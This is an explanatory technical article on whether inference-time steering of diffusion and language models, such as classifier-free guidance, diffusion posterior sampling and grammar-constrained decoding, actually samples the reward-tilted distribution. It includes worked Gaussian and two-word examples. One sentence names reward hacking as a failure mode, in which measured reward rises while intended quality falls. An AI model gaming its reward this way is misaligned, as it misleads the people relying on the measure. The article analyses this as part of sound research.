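# Does gradient-based steering at inference time sample the reward-tilted distribution?

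## What is the reward-tilted distribution?

A generative model is a trained system that produces new examples of some kind of data, such as pictures, protein structures or text. The same request usually gives different outputs on different runs, so it is natural to describe the model as a probability distribution p over everything it could produce. Each run draws one sample from p. People often prefer some outputs to others, and they can express this preference as a reward, a function r that scores each finished output. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) mentions rewards for how well an image fits its text prompt, how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, and how stable a designed protein is. In some of the paper's own experiments, the reward is how blue the picture is.

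One way to get higher scores is to retrain the model. Steering at inference time leaves the model's weights alone and changes the generation process. "Higher scores" is a vague goal, though, and it does not settle what the steered model ought to produce. The designers of many steering methods name a precise one, the reward-tilted distribution:

p*(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z

The unsteered model p is the base model. The number λ ≥ 0 is the steering strength, and Z is the average of exp(λ r(x)) over the base model's outputs, which makes the new probabilities sum to one. (Notation varies. Many papers divide the reward by a temperature instead of multiplying it by λ, so that a small number means strong steering.)

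Suppose a model asked for a fox draws a red fox 90% of the time and an arctic fox 10% of the time, and that arctic foxes have a reward of 1 and red foxes a reward of 0. At λ = log 9 ≈ 2.2, the tilt multiplies the arctic fox's weight by 9, from 0.1 to 0.9. The red fox's weight stays at 0.9, so under p* each kind of fox appears half of the time.

Adding 10 to every reward changes Z but not the distribution. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ means little without the scale of the reward. Two outputs with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under p. An output with zero probability under p still has zero probability after the tilt, whatever its reward.

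### Sampling and optimising

Sampling from a distribution is a different goal from finding one good picture. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, explains the difference using a distribution with two modes, meaning separate regions of high probability, each with half of the total. An optimiser can correctly return a point in just one mode, but a sampler has to visit both equally often.

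Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if developers train a language model only to maximise expected reward, and one text has the highest score, the best possible model puts all of its probability on that text. This happens even if the reward is perfect. Researchers have seen milder versions, with losses of fluency and variety, in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Korbak and colleagues grant that in translation one could reasonably care only about the single best output. They reply that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often a poor one.

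At λ = 0, the reward-tilted distribution is the base model's distribution. As λ grows without limit, it concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026, *The Tilted Sampling Problem*).

### Where the exponential comes from

Plenty of other increasing functions of the reward would also favour high scores. The exponential comes out of a particular trade-off between reward and closeness to the base model, where the measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

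KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

This is the average, over draws from q, of the log of how many times more likely the draw is under q than under p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the fox example, KL(p*‖p) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats. Reversing the order gives a different value, KL(p‖p*) ≈ 0.37 nats.

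Now look for the distribution q that maximises E_q[r] − KL(q‖p)/λ, the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model. Substituting the formula for p* into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(q‖p*) = KL(q‖p) − λ E_q[r] + log Z

and, after dividing by λ and rearranging,

E_q[r] − KL(q‖p)/λ = (log Z)/λ − KL(q‖p*)/λ.

The log Z term does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is only at q = p*. *S^3* (2026), a paper on search methods for diffusion language models, traces this result to 1975 work by Donsker and Varadhan and states it for maximising reward under a cap on the divergence instead of a penalty. The solution is again a tilted distribution, and the size of the cap determines λ.

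In the fox example, a model that drew only arctic foxes would earn the full reward of 1, but its divergence from the base model would be log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, so it would score 1 − 2.30/2.20 ≈ −0.05. The unsteered model scores 0.10 and the even split scores 0.27. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh point out that any other distribution q scores exactly KL(q‖p*)/λ less than p*, so sampling error can be expressed in units of reward.

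The same objective is the standard idealisation of how developers fine-tune language models on human preferences or on answers that a program can check (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026). Practical training algorithms optimise substitutes for this objective, but in theory fine-tuning and steering have the same target.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(λ r(x)) as the likelihood, and p* as the posterior. This reading can be literal. Lu shows that if y is a class label or a prompt and the reward is log p(y|x), then at λ = 1 the tilted distribution is exactly p(x|y), the distribution of outputs given y. Setting λ = 2 counts the same evidence twice. For a reward like blueness, the likelihood isn't based on an observation, so the Bayesian language is a formal convenience.

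The reward-tilted distribution is still a useful concept because it separates two ways a steered model can go wrong. The target distribution may be bad because the reward r doesn't capture what people want, or the sampler may fail to draw from a good target. Either failure can cause reward hacking, in which measured reward rises while what the designers meant to measure gets worse.

### A case with an exact answer

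For most models nobody can write p* in a usable closed form. The Gaussian case is an exception. Let the base model be N(μ, σ²), a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let the reward be −(x − a)², which is highest at the point a. Up to a constant,

log p*(x) = −(x − μ)²/(2σ²) − λ(x − a)².

A sum of two quadratics is a quadratic, so p* is Gaussian too. The coefficient of x² shows that one over the new variance is 1/σ² + 2λ, and completing the square gives the mean:

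variance = σ²/(1 + 2λσ²)

mean = μ + [2λσ²/(1 + 2λσ²)] (a − μ)

So the mean moves a fraction 2λσ²/(1 + 2λσ²) of the way from μ to a. Dandapanthula and Boffi use the many-dimensional version as their benchmark for exact steering. With μ = 0, σ² = 1 and a = 3, the formulas give:

| λ | Mean | Variance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | −1.33 |
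| 10 | 2.86 | 0.048 | −0.07 |

The mean approaches a but never passes it, and at large λ the variance shrinks like 1/(2λ). A sampler whose mean passes a, or whose outputs have a smaller variance than this, is not sampling p*.

Average reward is a poor way to detect such errors. Suppose a sampler at λ = 1 has the correct mean of 2 but only a third of the correct variance. Its average reward is −1.11, higher than the true target's −1.33, even though its distribution is 0.22 nats from p*.

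### Three distances, and why KL is a choice

KL divergence is one of several ways to measure how far a sampler is from its target. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any one event. In the fox example, the total variation between the base model and the tilted target is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other (the common Wasserstein-2 version takes the square root of the average squared distance). Lu compares a distribution that always gives 0 with one that always gives a tiny number ε. Their Wasserstein distance is ε, but their total variation is 1, the maximum, and their KL divergence is infinite, because the two never produce the same output.

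Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a bound on KL also bounds total variation. No such general rule relates the Wasserstein distance to either of the other two. For example, moving one millionth of the probability very far barely changes total variation but can dominate the Wasserstein distance.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters for steering. Suppose the target is the even split of foxes and a sampler q draws only arctic ones. Then KL(q‖p*) is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while KL(p*‖q) is infinite. The derivation above uses KL(q‖p*), which gives a fairly small penalty to a sampler that drops a whole mode.

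The trade-off doesn't have to use KL. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a squared Wasserstein penalty, which gives a different kind of target. The optimal procedure then draws an output from the base model and moves it to a nearby point with a higher reward, rather than reweighting outputs as under a KL penalty. It stops where moving further would increase the penalty more than the reward.

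In their example, the base model has two equal modes, centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². Under the KL tilt at λ = 1, the left mode's share of the probability drops from 50% to about 11%. Its centre moves only to about −1.5, because the tilt reweights outputs within the mode. Under a Wasserstein penalty with coefficient 0.15, each output y moves to 1 + y/2, so the left mode's centre moves from −2 to 0 and its share stays at 50%.

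The base density at 0 is about a thirtieth of its value at the modes, so the Wasserstein version would regularly produce samples that the base model almost never does. That is a reason to prefer KL if nothing between the modes looks like a real picture, but Wasserstein is the better fit when the aim is a small edit to each output. Moitra and colleagues treat neither as canonical, and they show that the choice also changes which rewards an efficient algorithm can handle.

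### How diffusion and language models generate

Diffusion models produce an output by removing noise, reversing a fixed process that gradually adds Gaussian noise to a training image x₀ until none of the image remains. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes these models as the basis of state-of-the-art generators of images, audio and video. At time t in the noising process, the image is xₜ = aₜx₀ + σₜz, where z is random Gaussian noise, aₜ measures how much of the original image remains and σₜ measures how much noise there is.

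A neural network then learns to predict the noise in such mixtures. Lu shows that this is equivalent to learning the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noised data, which points from xₜ toward nearby images that are more probable at that noise level. The score also gives a denoised prediction, the average of all the clean images that could lie behind xₜ:

E[x₀ | xₜ] = (xₜ + σₜ² · score) / aₜ

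This prediction is an average, so it may not be a possible output. For example, if the data are −1 and 1 in equal proportion and the noised value is 0, the denoised prediction is 0, which never occurs in the data. For images at high noise levels, the prediction tends to be blurry.

Generation starts from pure noise. Each step moves the current image a short way along the score, corrects for the shrinking by aₜ, and adds a little fresh noise. Dandapanthula and Boffi use 28 steps in their experiments with the image model FLUX.1. If the score is exact and the steps are small enough, the partly denoised images at every noise level have the same distribution as real images noised to that level, so the finished images have the distribution of the data. A deterministic variant leaves out the fresh noise and adjusts the size of the movement, and its images have the same distribution at each noise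 level. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the process as going from coarse structure to fine detail. A steering method can add its own term at many points along the way.

A language model writes from left to right. Its units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the sampler draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end-of-text symbol. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. That makes the model a distribution over complete texts, and the definition of p* applies to it unchanged. (Diffusion language models, a newer alternative, work on a whole block of text at once.)

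Sampling from p takes little compute in both cases, but the formula for p* doesn't provide a comparable way to sample from p*. A typical vocabulary has on the order of ten thousand tokens, and several paragraphs of English have a length on the order of a hundred tokens (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026, *Large Language Models*). That allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ different texts, far too many to score them all and compute Z by summing over them. The reward is also defined only for a finished text or image, while steering has to begin with the first token or the first step away from pure noise.

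## What would exact steering have to compute at each step?

Checking whether the unfinished output looks good so far does not give exact steering, and a two-word text is enough to show why.

Suppose the base model starts with word A or word B, each with probability 1/2. The second word makes the text acceptable with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The target is the base model's distribution given that the text is acceptable. Out of every 100 texts from the base model, on average 50 are acceptable, of which 5 start with A and 45 start with B. The target therefore gives A a probability of 5/50 = 0.1.

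Now take a filter that blocks only bad final words. Neither A nor B is bad in itself, so the filter leaves A at 0.5 and then forces an acceptable ending. Every text it produces is acceptable, but A comes first five times as often as it should. To sample correctly, the sampler has to weight each first word by the probability that it leads to an acceptable ending, which is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Multiplying each of these by 0.5 and rescaling gives 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

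The same method works for a softer preference. Let acceptable texts have a reward of 1 and the others 0, with λ = log 9, so that acceptable texts get a weight of 9 and the others a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 after A and 8.2 after B, and A's probability under p* is 1.8/10 = 0.18. These averages are values of the look-ahead function:

h(xₜ) = E[exp(λ r(finished output)) | xₜ]

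Here xₜ is the unfinished output, and the average runs over all the ways the base model could finish it.

This faulty kind of filter is widely used. Software that makes language models write valid JSON or SQL usually removes the tokens that would break the grammar at each step, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, where a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros and a string that starts with 1 can continue freely. There are 17 valid strings, and a model that picks digits at random should produce each with probability 1/17, but filtering gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

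*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that such filtering amounts to setting h to 1 for every allowed token. It is exact at a given step only if the true h is the same for all allowed tokens. When the language model Qwen3-8B wrote balanced brackets, the total variation distance between the filtered distribution and the correct one was 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. This is an extreme case, since the unfiltered model produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68.

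### The exact rule for text

Let s be the text so far and sv the same text with the token v added. The probability that a text drawn from p* begins with s is the sum of p* over all completions of s, which comes to

p*(s) = p(s) h(s) / Z.

Dividing the same formula for sv by this one gives the exact next-token rule:

p*(v | s) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s)

So exact steering multiplies each token's usual probability by the ratio of h after the token to h before it. Over a whole text the intermediate values of h cancel, leaving h(finished text)/h(empty text) = exp(λ r)/Z, as the definition of p* requires. Averaging over the next token also gives a recursion:

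h(s) = Σᵥ p(v | s) h(sv)

In principle one could start from the finished texts, where h is just exp(λ r), and work backwards.

The function has several names because researchers in different fields use it. Probabilists call it a Doob h-function. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call it the optimal twist, and mention "prefix scorer" as another name. In reinforcement learning the usual quantity is the soft value V = (log h)/λ, for which the recursion becomes

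V(s) = (1/λ) log Σᵥ p(v | s) exp(λ V(sv)).

The soft value lies between the average reward of the completions and the best reward among them, and it moves toward the best as λ grows. In the softer version of the two-word example, V after A is 0.27, while the average reward after A is 0.1.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) interpret h another way in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*. If the reward has a maximum, r_max, and we accept each finished output with probability exp(λ(r − r_max)), the accepted outputs have exactly the distribution p*. Up to a constant factor, h is then the probability that an unfinished output will be accepted once it is finished.

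### The exact rule for diffusion

A diffusion sampler needs the score at each noise level, so steering it exactly means finding the score of the noised target. Write pₜ for the density of noised outputs of the base model, and p*ₜ for the density after the same noising of draws from p*. Lu derives the relation between the two. By definition,

p*ₜ(x) = (1/Z) ∫ p(xₜ = x | x₀) p(x₀) exp(λ r(x₀)) dx₀.

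By Bayes' rule, p(xₜ = x | x₀) p(x₀) equals pₜ(x) p(x₀ | xₜ = x). The factor pₜ(x) doesn't depend on x₀, so it comes out of the integral, and what remains is the average of exp(λ r(x₀)) over the clean images that could lie behind x:

p*ₜ(x) = pₜ(x) hₜ(x) / Z

Taking logs and then gradients removes Z:

∇ log p*ₜ(x) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log hₜ(x)

The score of the noised target is the base score plus ∇ log h. A sampler that adds this term at every noise level is exact, apart from errors due to the learned score and the finite step size. At the highest noise level, x contains essentially no information about the image, so h is essentially constant and generation can start from the same pure noise as it would without steering.

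As with text, exact steering in a diffusion model multiplies the probability of each possible next state by h(next)/h(current). Over a short step, this ratio is approximately exp(∇ log h · displacement). Multiplying a Gaussian by this factor only shifts its mean, by the step's variance times ∇ log h. Tokens are discrete, so a text sampler has to compare h across all the candidate tokens instead. In both cases, errors in estimating h matter only if they change h by different factors in different states.

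### Why h is hard to compute

The function h is defined as an average over every possible completion, and even with ten tokens left there are far too many completions to list. Shortcuts exist for simple constraints, but Nie and colleagues prove that exact computation is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, the class of rules that covers nested brackets. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a difficult search problem. The result holds even if the base model picks each token independently.

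For images, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Guide Your Flow* that the exact correction requires following all the random paths out of the current state. Lu writes a differential equation for h, but warns that solving it is no easier than computing the average.

Sampling some completions takes less computation, but still a lot. With 28 generation steps, running 8 full completions before each step takes more than 3,000 evaluations of the network, compared with 28 for unsteered generation. If good outcomes are rare, a handful of completions will usually include none of them.

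### What samplers use instead

A small example shows how the common substitutes behave. The data are −1 and 1 in equal proportion, the reward is r(x) = x, and λ = 2, so the target produces 1 about 98% of the time. The noised value is xₜ = x₀ + z, where z is standard Gaussian noise. Under the base model, the two clean values are equally likely at xₜ = 0, but at xₜ = −2 the probability of 1 is only 1.8%. The table shows the term each method adds to the score, with the sampling estimate averaged over many repetitions.

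| Method | At xₜ = 0 | At xₜ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, ∇ log h | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Reward at the noisy state | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Reward at the denoised prediction | 2.00 | 0.14 |
| Eight sampled completions | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Network trained on the mean reward | 2.00 | 0.14 |

The method that takes the least compute uses **the reward at the current noisy state**, scoring xₜ as if it were already finished. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022) points out that an earlier approximation of this kind is correct only when no noise is left. In the example, this method pushes equally hard everywhere, whatever xₜ implies about the clean value. Real reward models' scores for noisy images may also mean little, because people train these models on clean images.

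**The reward at the denoised prediction.** The same paper introduced diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) for tasks such as recovering a picture from a noisy, incomplete measurement y. In these tasks, the exact h is the average of p(y | x₀) over the possible clean images x₀. DPS replaces this average with p(y | x̂₀), where x̂₀ is the denoised prediction, and differentiates through the denoising network to get a gradient in xₜ. For a general reward, it replaces log h with λ r(x̂₀).

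This replacement involves two different errors. One is that the reward of an average is not the average reward. If the reward in the example were x², both possible outputs would score 1, so there would be nothing to steer toward. But the prediction at xₜ = 0 is 0, which scores 0, and DPS would push nearby states away from it. The other error remains even for a linear reward, where the reward of the average does equal the average reward. It comes from the exponential:

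log E[exp(λ r) | xₜ] = λ E[r | xₜ] + (λ²/2) Var[r | xₜ] + …

DPS with a linear reward keeps only the first term, the average reward, which Lu notes agrees with the exact expression only to first order in λ. The variance term that DPS omits favours states whose outcome is still uncertain. At xₜ = −2, the variance grows as xₜ moves toward 0, so the exact method pushes toward 0 nearly seven times as hard as DPS. At xₜ = 0, DPS pushes about twice as hard as the exact method.

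The DPS paper calls the difference between the exact average and its replacement the Jensen gap, and bounds it by a term proportional to the average distance between the possible clean images and x̂₀. That distance shrinks as the noise disappears, so the approximation is good late in generation and worst early on, when the sampler determines the coarse structure. Huang and colleagues argue that DPS is better understood as a rough version of a different procedure, which makes the best small adjustment at each moment, assuming no more steering will follow. If so, there is no particular reason to expect DPS to sample from p*.

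**An average over k sampled completions.** This method estimates h by (1/k) Σ exp(λ r(zᵢ)), where z₁ to zₖ are random completions of xₜ. The estimate is right on average, but steering needs the gradient of log h. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steepest Guidance* that taking the logarithm of an average introduces a bias for any finite k, which disappears only as k goes to infinity. Dandapanthula and Boffi add that k is usually small in practice because of the computation required.

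The form of the bias depends on how one takes the gradient. The plug-in version differentiates the reward of each completion with respect to xₜ. At k = 1 the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the average push is the gradient of λ E[r | xₜ], without the variance term. Takakura and colleagues show that the plug-in estimate is still unbiased for Gaussian data with the reward r(x) = x, because the variance of the completions is the same at every xₜ and the missing term has zero gradient.

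The REINFORCE version, which the table uses, weights the gradient of each completion's log-probability by that completion's exponential reward. It doesn't differentiate the reward, so it works with rewards that have no gradient, such as the output of a chemistry program. Takakura and colleagues found it heavily biased even in their Gaussian case. With k = 1 the reward cancels out, and the average push is zero. With k = 8 the estimate is nearly right at xₜ = 0. But at xₜ = −2 there is an 86% chance that none of the eight completions ends at 1, and then the estimate is a very small push in the wrong direction. When one does end at 1, the estimate jumps to about 1.7.

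Zhu and colleagues use a related estimator and have the same problem. They compute ∇ log h as ∇h/h, which can become very large when the estimate of h is close to zero, so they put a floor under the denominator. They attribute the problem to a limitation of the base model, which hardly ever produces what the user wants. That seems fair, but the floor still changes the distribution being sampled.

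**A learned value network.** The remaining option is to do most of the computation in advance, by training a network to predict h or log h from the unfinished output. Its accuracy depends partly on the training target. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) joins the early layers of an image generator to the later layers of a reward model, and trains the result to predict the clean image's reward from a noisy image. With a squared-error loss, the best possible network returns E[r | xₜ], not the soft value. The paper uses this target because it made training more stable. In the example, a network that predicted E[r | xₜ] perfectly would give the last row of the table.

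For text, Zhao and colleagues describe several ways to learn h, including training a network to satisfy the token recursion. Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 unfiltered completions for each grammar, recorded which were valid, and trained a small model to predict validity from the grammar parser's state and the next token. Averaged over grammars, the KL divergence from the correct distribution was 4 to 5 times lower than with filtering alone, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. The small model ignores most of the text so far, so it gives the same estimate for two texts in the same parser state even if the language model would continue them very differently.

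Nie and colleagues bound the effect of such errors. Let h̄ be the average of h over the allowed tokens, weighted by their filtered probabilities. If every estimate of h is within δ of the true value and h̄ > δ, the total variation error at that step is at most δ/(h̄ − δ). In the two-word example h̄ is 0.5, so an error of 0.05 can shift the first word's probabilities by at most 0.11. If h̄ is one in ten million, as for Qwen3-8B's brackets, the bound does not apply to estimates accurate only to within one in a million, because δ is larger than h̄.

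## Does guidance toward a class or a prompt sample the distribution it was derived from?

People most often steer image generators toward a class label, such as "fox", or toward a text prompt. Write z for the label or prompt, and p(z|x) for the probability that it belongs to the finished image x. If the reward is log p(z|x) and λ = 1 + w, the reward-tilted distribution becomes

p*(x) ∝ p(x) p(z|x)^(1+w).

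At w = −1 this is the base model, and at w = 0 it is the conditional distribution p(x|z). Users normally choose a positive w, which favours unusually clear examples of the label. (Many papers quote a guidance scale γ = 1 + w instead.)

Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance, from 2021, uses a classifier trained on noised images. At each step it adds the gradient of the classifier's log-probability to the base score:

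guided score = ∇ log pₜ(x) + (1 + w) ∇ log pₜ(z|x)

Ho and Salimans removed the separate classifier in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They train one network to estimate the score both with and without the label, by replacing the label with a blank in some of the training examples. Bayes' rule turns the classifier's gradient into the difference between the two scores, so the formula becomes

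guided score = (1 + w) ∇ log pₜ(x|z) − w ∇ log pₜ(x).

This is now the standard method for text-to-image models. With perfect networks the two formulas are equal, and the results below apply to both.

### Where the derivation goes wrong

At zero noise, the guided score is exactly the score of p*. But a diffusion sampler needs the score of the noised target at every noise level, which means tilting the clean distribution first and then adding noise. The guided score comes from the opposite order, adding noise first and tilting afterwards, and the two orders generally give different distributions. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, credit Du and colleagues with first pointing this out in 2023. (Guidance in discrete diffusion models has a similar bias, which sequential Monte Carlo can correct.)

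The look-ahead function shows what the wrong order leaves out. Exact steering needs

h(xₜ) = E[p(z|x₀)^(1+w) | xₜ].

A perfect classifier for noised images returns the average of p(z|x₀) over the clean images that could lie behind xₜ. Guidance raises this average to a power, so in place of h it uses

(E[p(z|x₀) | xₜ])^(1+w).

The two quantities agree at w = 0. For positive w, the average of a power is larger than the power of the average whenever the possible clean images fit the label with different probabilities. Suppose w = 2, so the power is 3. One noised image is equally likely to turn into either of two clean images, which fit the label with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A second noised image leads only to clean images that fit with probability 0.5. Guidance assigns both noised images the value 0.5³ = 0.125. The exact value is (0.729 + 0.001)/2 = 0.365 for the first and 0.125 for the second.

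So guidance gives too little weight to states whose outcome is still undecided, much as DPS does when it drops the variance term. Consistent with this, *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found that classifier guidance pushed generation paths away from the classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier is uncertain.

### Samples at the edge of the class

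*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) starts with two classes that do not overlap, so p(z|x) is 1 at every point in the chosen class and 0 at every point in the other. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power does not change it, so the target is p(x|z) for every w above −1.

In this case h is pₜ(z|xₜ). Exact steering adds the gradient of its logarithm once, whereas guidance adds it 1 + w times. The extra weight pushes samples away from the other class. In a two-dimensional test with uniform classes, samples gathered at the far edge of the chosen class as w increased, even though the reward is no higher there, because every point in the class fits the label equally well.

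Chidambaram and colleagues prove a one-dimensional version for the deterministic sampler with exact scores. The classes occupy the intervals [α₁, α₂] and [−α₂, −α₁], with suitable bounds on the densities. For large w, all but an exponentially small share of the samples land in a strip next to the outer edge α₂. The guaranteed width of the strip shrinks like 1/√(ln w), so raising w from 10 to 10,000 only halves it.

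Their other main example guides samples toward the right-hand class in an equal mixture of N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), where the classes overlap and have no edges. For large w, nearly all samples land at distances on the order of √w or more. The target also moves outward, because points farther to the right belong more clearly to the right-hand class, but the position of its peak grows only roughly as ½ ln w.

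The guided equation is simple enough here to see why. Let a be the fraction of the signal that remains in the noised value, so that a rises from 0 to 1 during generation. Substituting the two scores gives

dx/da = 1 + w(1 − tanh(ax)).

Without guidance, x moves a total distance of 1, which takes the centre of the noise to the centre of the class. The guidance term is near its full strength w at the start, when the noised value contains almost no information about the class, and the term fades only once ax is well above 1. At w = 10, solving the equation numerically shows that the guided samples have a median of about 3.7. The target has a mean of about 1.9, with only about 1% of its probability above 3.7.

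With more classes, the effect of guidance depends on where the target class lies relative to the others. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) shows that in high-dimensional data with many classes, samples concentrate at the edge only for "surface" classes, those on the outside of the arrangement. In the experiments of *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024), very strong guidance toward the middle of three Gaussian classes split that class into two clusters.

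All of these results assume exact scores. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that, for any positive level of score error, however small, there are classes and score estimates within that error for which a large enough w sends nearly all samples outside the support of the data. This is a worst-case result, and not every small error has this effect. In the example with intervals, strong guidance first carries a sample past the edge of the class, and the exact score then brings it back. A network has seen few training examples in that region, so errors there can keep the sample from returning. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest choosing the largest w at which paths do not swing out and back.

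Strong guidance degrades generated images in a way that would fit this account. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares small images generated from the same starting noise at different guidance strengths. Moderate guidance sharpened several of the vehicles pictured. At w = 9 the colours were saturated and fine detail was gone, and at w = 19 patches of saturated colour hid much of the vehicle. The images alone don't show how much of this comes from score errors and how much from the bias that remains with perfect scores.

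### The sampler changes the answer

An unguided diffusion model produces the same distribution whether the sampler adds fresh noise at each step (DDPM) or not (DDIM). Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that guidance breaks this equivalence. Their example has p(x) = N(0, 2) and p(x|z) = N(0, 1), and they solve both samplers exactly. All the distributions are Gaussian with mean zero, so only the variances differ:

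- target: 2/(w + 2)
- stochastic sampler: (2 − 2^(−2w))/(2w + 1)
- deterministic sampler: 2^(−w)

| w | Target | Stochastic | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

At large guidance weight w, the stochastic sampler ends up with about half of the target's variance, while the deterministic sampler's variance shrinks exponentially as w grows. The deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise, which is valid only if the score it uses matches the distribution the samples have at that moment, and under guidance it doesn't.

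Bradley and Nakkiran also give a positive description of the stochastic version. It uses Langevin dynamics, a method that samples a fixed distribution by repeatedly moving a short way along its score and adding noise. Run for long enough, under mild conditions, it converges to that distribution. They prove that in the limit of small steps, guidance at strength w alternates between two operations:

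1. a deterministic denoising step for the ordinary conditional distribution p(x|z), called the predictor;
2. a single Langevin step, called the corrector, toward the noised-then-tilted distribution with strength 2w.

The proof is that each operation contributes half the total movement along a score, and the average of ∇ log pₜ(x|z) and the guided score at 2w is the guided score at w.

The resulting distribution is hard to name because the predictor and the corrector target different distributions, and one Langevin step is not enough to reach the corrector's target. When Bradley and Nakkiran ran more Langevin steps per noise level on the image model Stable Diffusion XL, the effective strength of the guidance appeared to rise, and image quality tended to improve. A long enough Langevin run at zero noise would in principle sample p* exactly, because the guided score is correct there, but such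 runs take far too long to move between separate modes. The equivalence holds only for the stochastic sampler, and the deterministic one is more common.

Guidance can also produce samples that are less extreme and more spread out than the target. Pfrommer and colleagues solve a case in which the conditional distribution has several Gaussian modes, and the unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian with the same covariance as each mode, centred at an equal distance from all of them. They argue that a simpler unconditional distribution is realistic because unconditional networks tend to produce much poorer images. In one dimension, let p(x|z) have equal modes N(3, 1) and N(−3, 1), and let p(x) be N(0, 1). At w = 2, the target has modes at 9 and −9, each with variance 1. Their formula for the deterministic sampler puts the median of the upper mode at about 8.1, and the middle half of that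 mode's samples covers a range about a third wider than under the target.

In the same model, the samples are skewed toward the output that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero, but only up to a limit. To test this prediction, Pfrommer and colleagues used prompts for which the image model FLUX-Klein-9B splits almost evenly between two kinds of picture, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance increased, the predicted kind became more common, but the other did not disappear. An exact tilt could also shift such a split, so the test supports their description of guidance but does not measure how far guidance is from p*.

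### Does the error vanish in high dimensions?

These examples may not carry over to images, which have thousands of dimensions. In *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) study two Gaussian classes in d dimensions whose centres are 2√d apart. They find that, at any fixed w, guidance reproduces p(x|z) as d grows. In simulations with d = 200, guided samples were practically indistinguishable from unguided conditional ones. The later version, *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), reports that with d = 5 the mean overshot and the spread fell by about 15%.

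The explanation divides generation into two periods. Early on, the sample's class is not yet determined, and guidance speeds the sample toward the target class. Once the class is determined, the other class contributes almost nothing to the unconditional score, so the two scores in the guidance formula are nearly equal and guidance has little effect. The sample's fine structure forms in this later period, when the effect of the early push has faded. For finite d, the remaining overshoot is on the order of 1/√d relative to the size of the class mean.

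As d grows, the classes stop overlapping, so p* becomes p(x|z) for every w. Guidance therefore reaches the target only in a limit where the strength w no longer affects the target.

The fading also depends on the fresh noise of the stochastic sampler that Pavasovic and colleagues analyse. For the deterministic sampler, putting their class centres into the equation for dx/da above gives a shift of about 2.7 standard deviations at w = 10, however large d is. That shift is tiny compared with the distance between the classes but large compared with the width of one class.

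The distortion also depends on the number of classes. Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, extend the analysis to M Gaussian classes with random centres. The distortion still vanishes if M grows more slowly than exponentially in d, but it persists if M grows exponentially, because the classes crowd together and samples may settle into one late or never. When the label is continuous and jointly Gaussian with the data, guidance overshoots the mean and shrinks the variance in any number of dimensions. They conclude that overlap between classes causes the distortion, whatever the dimension.

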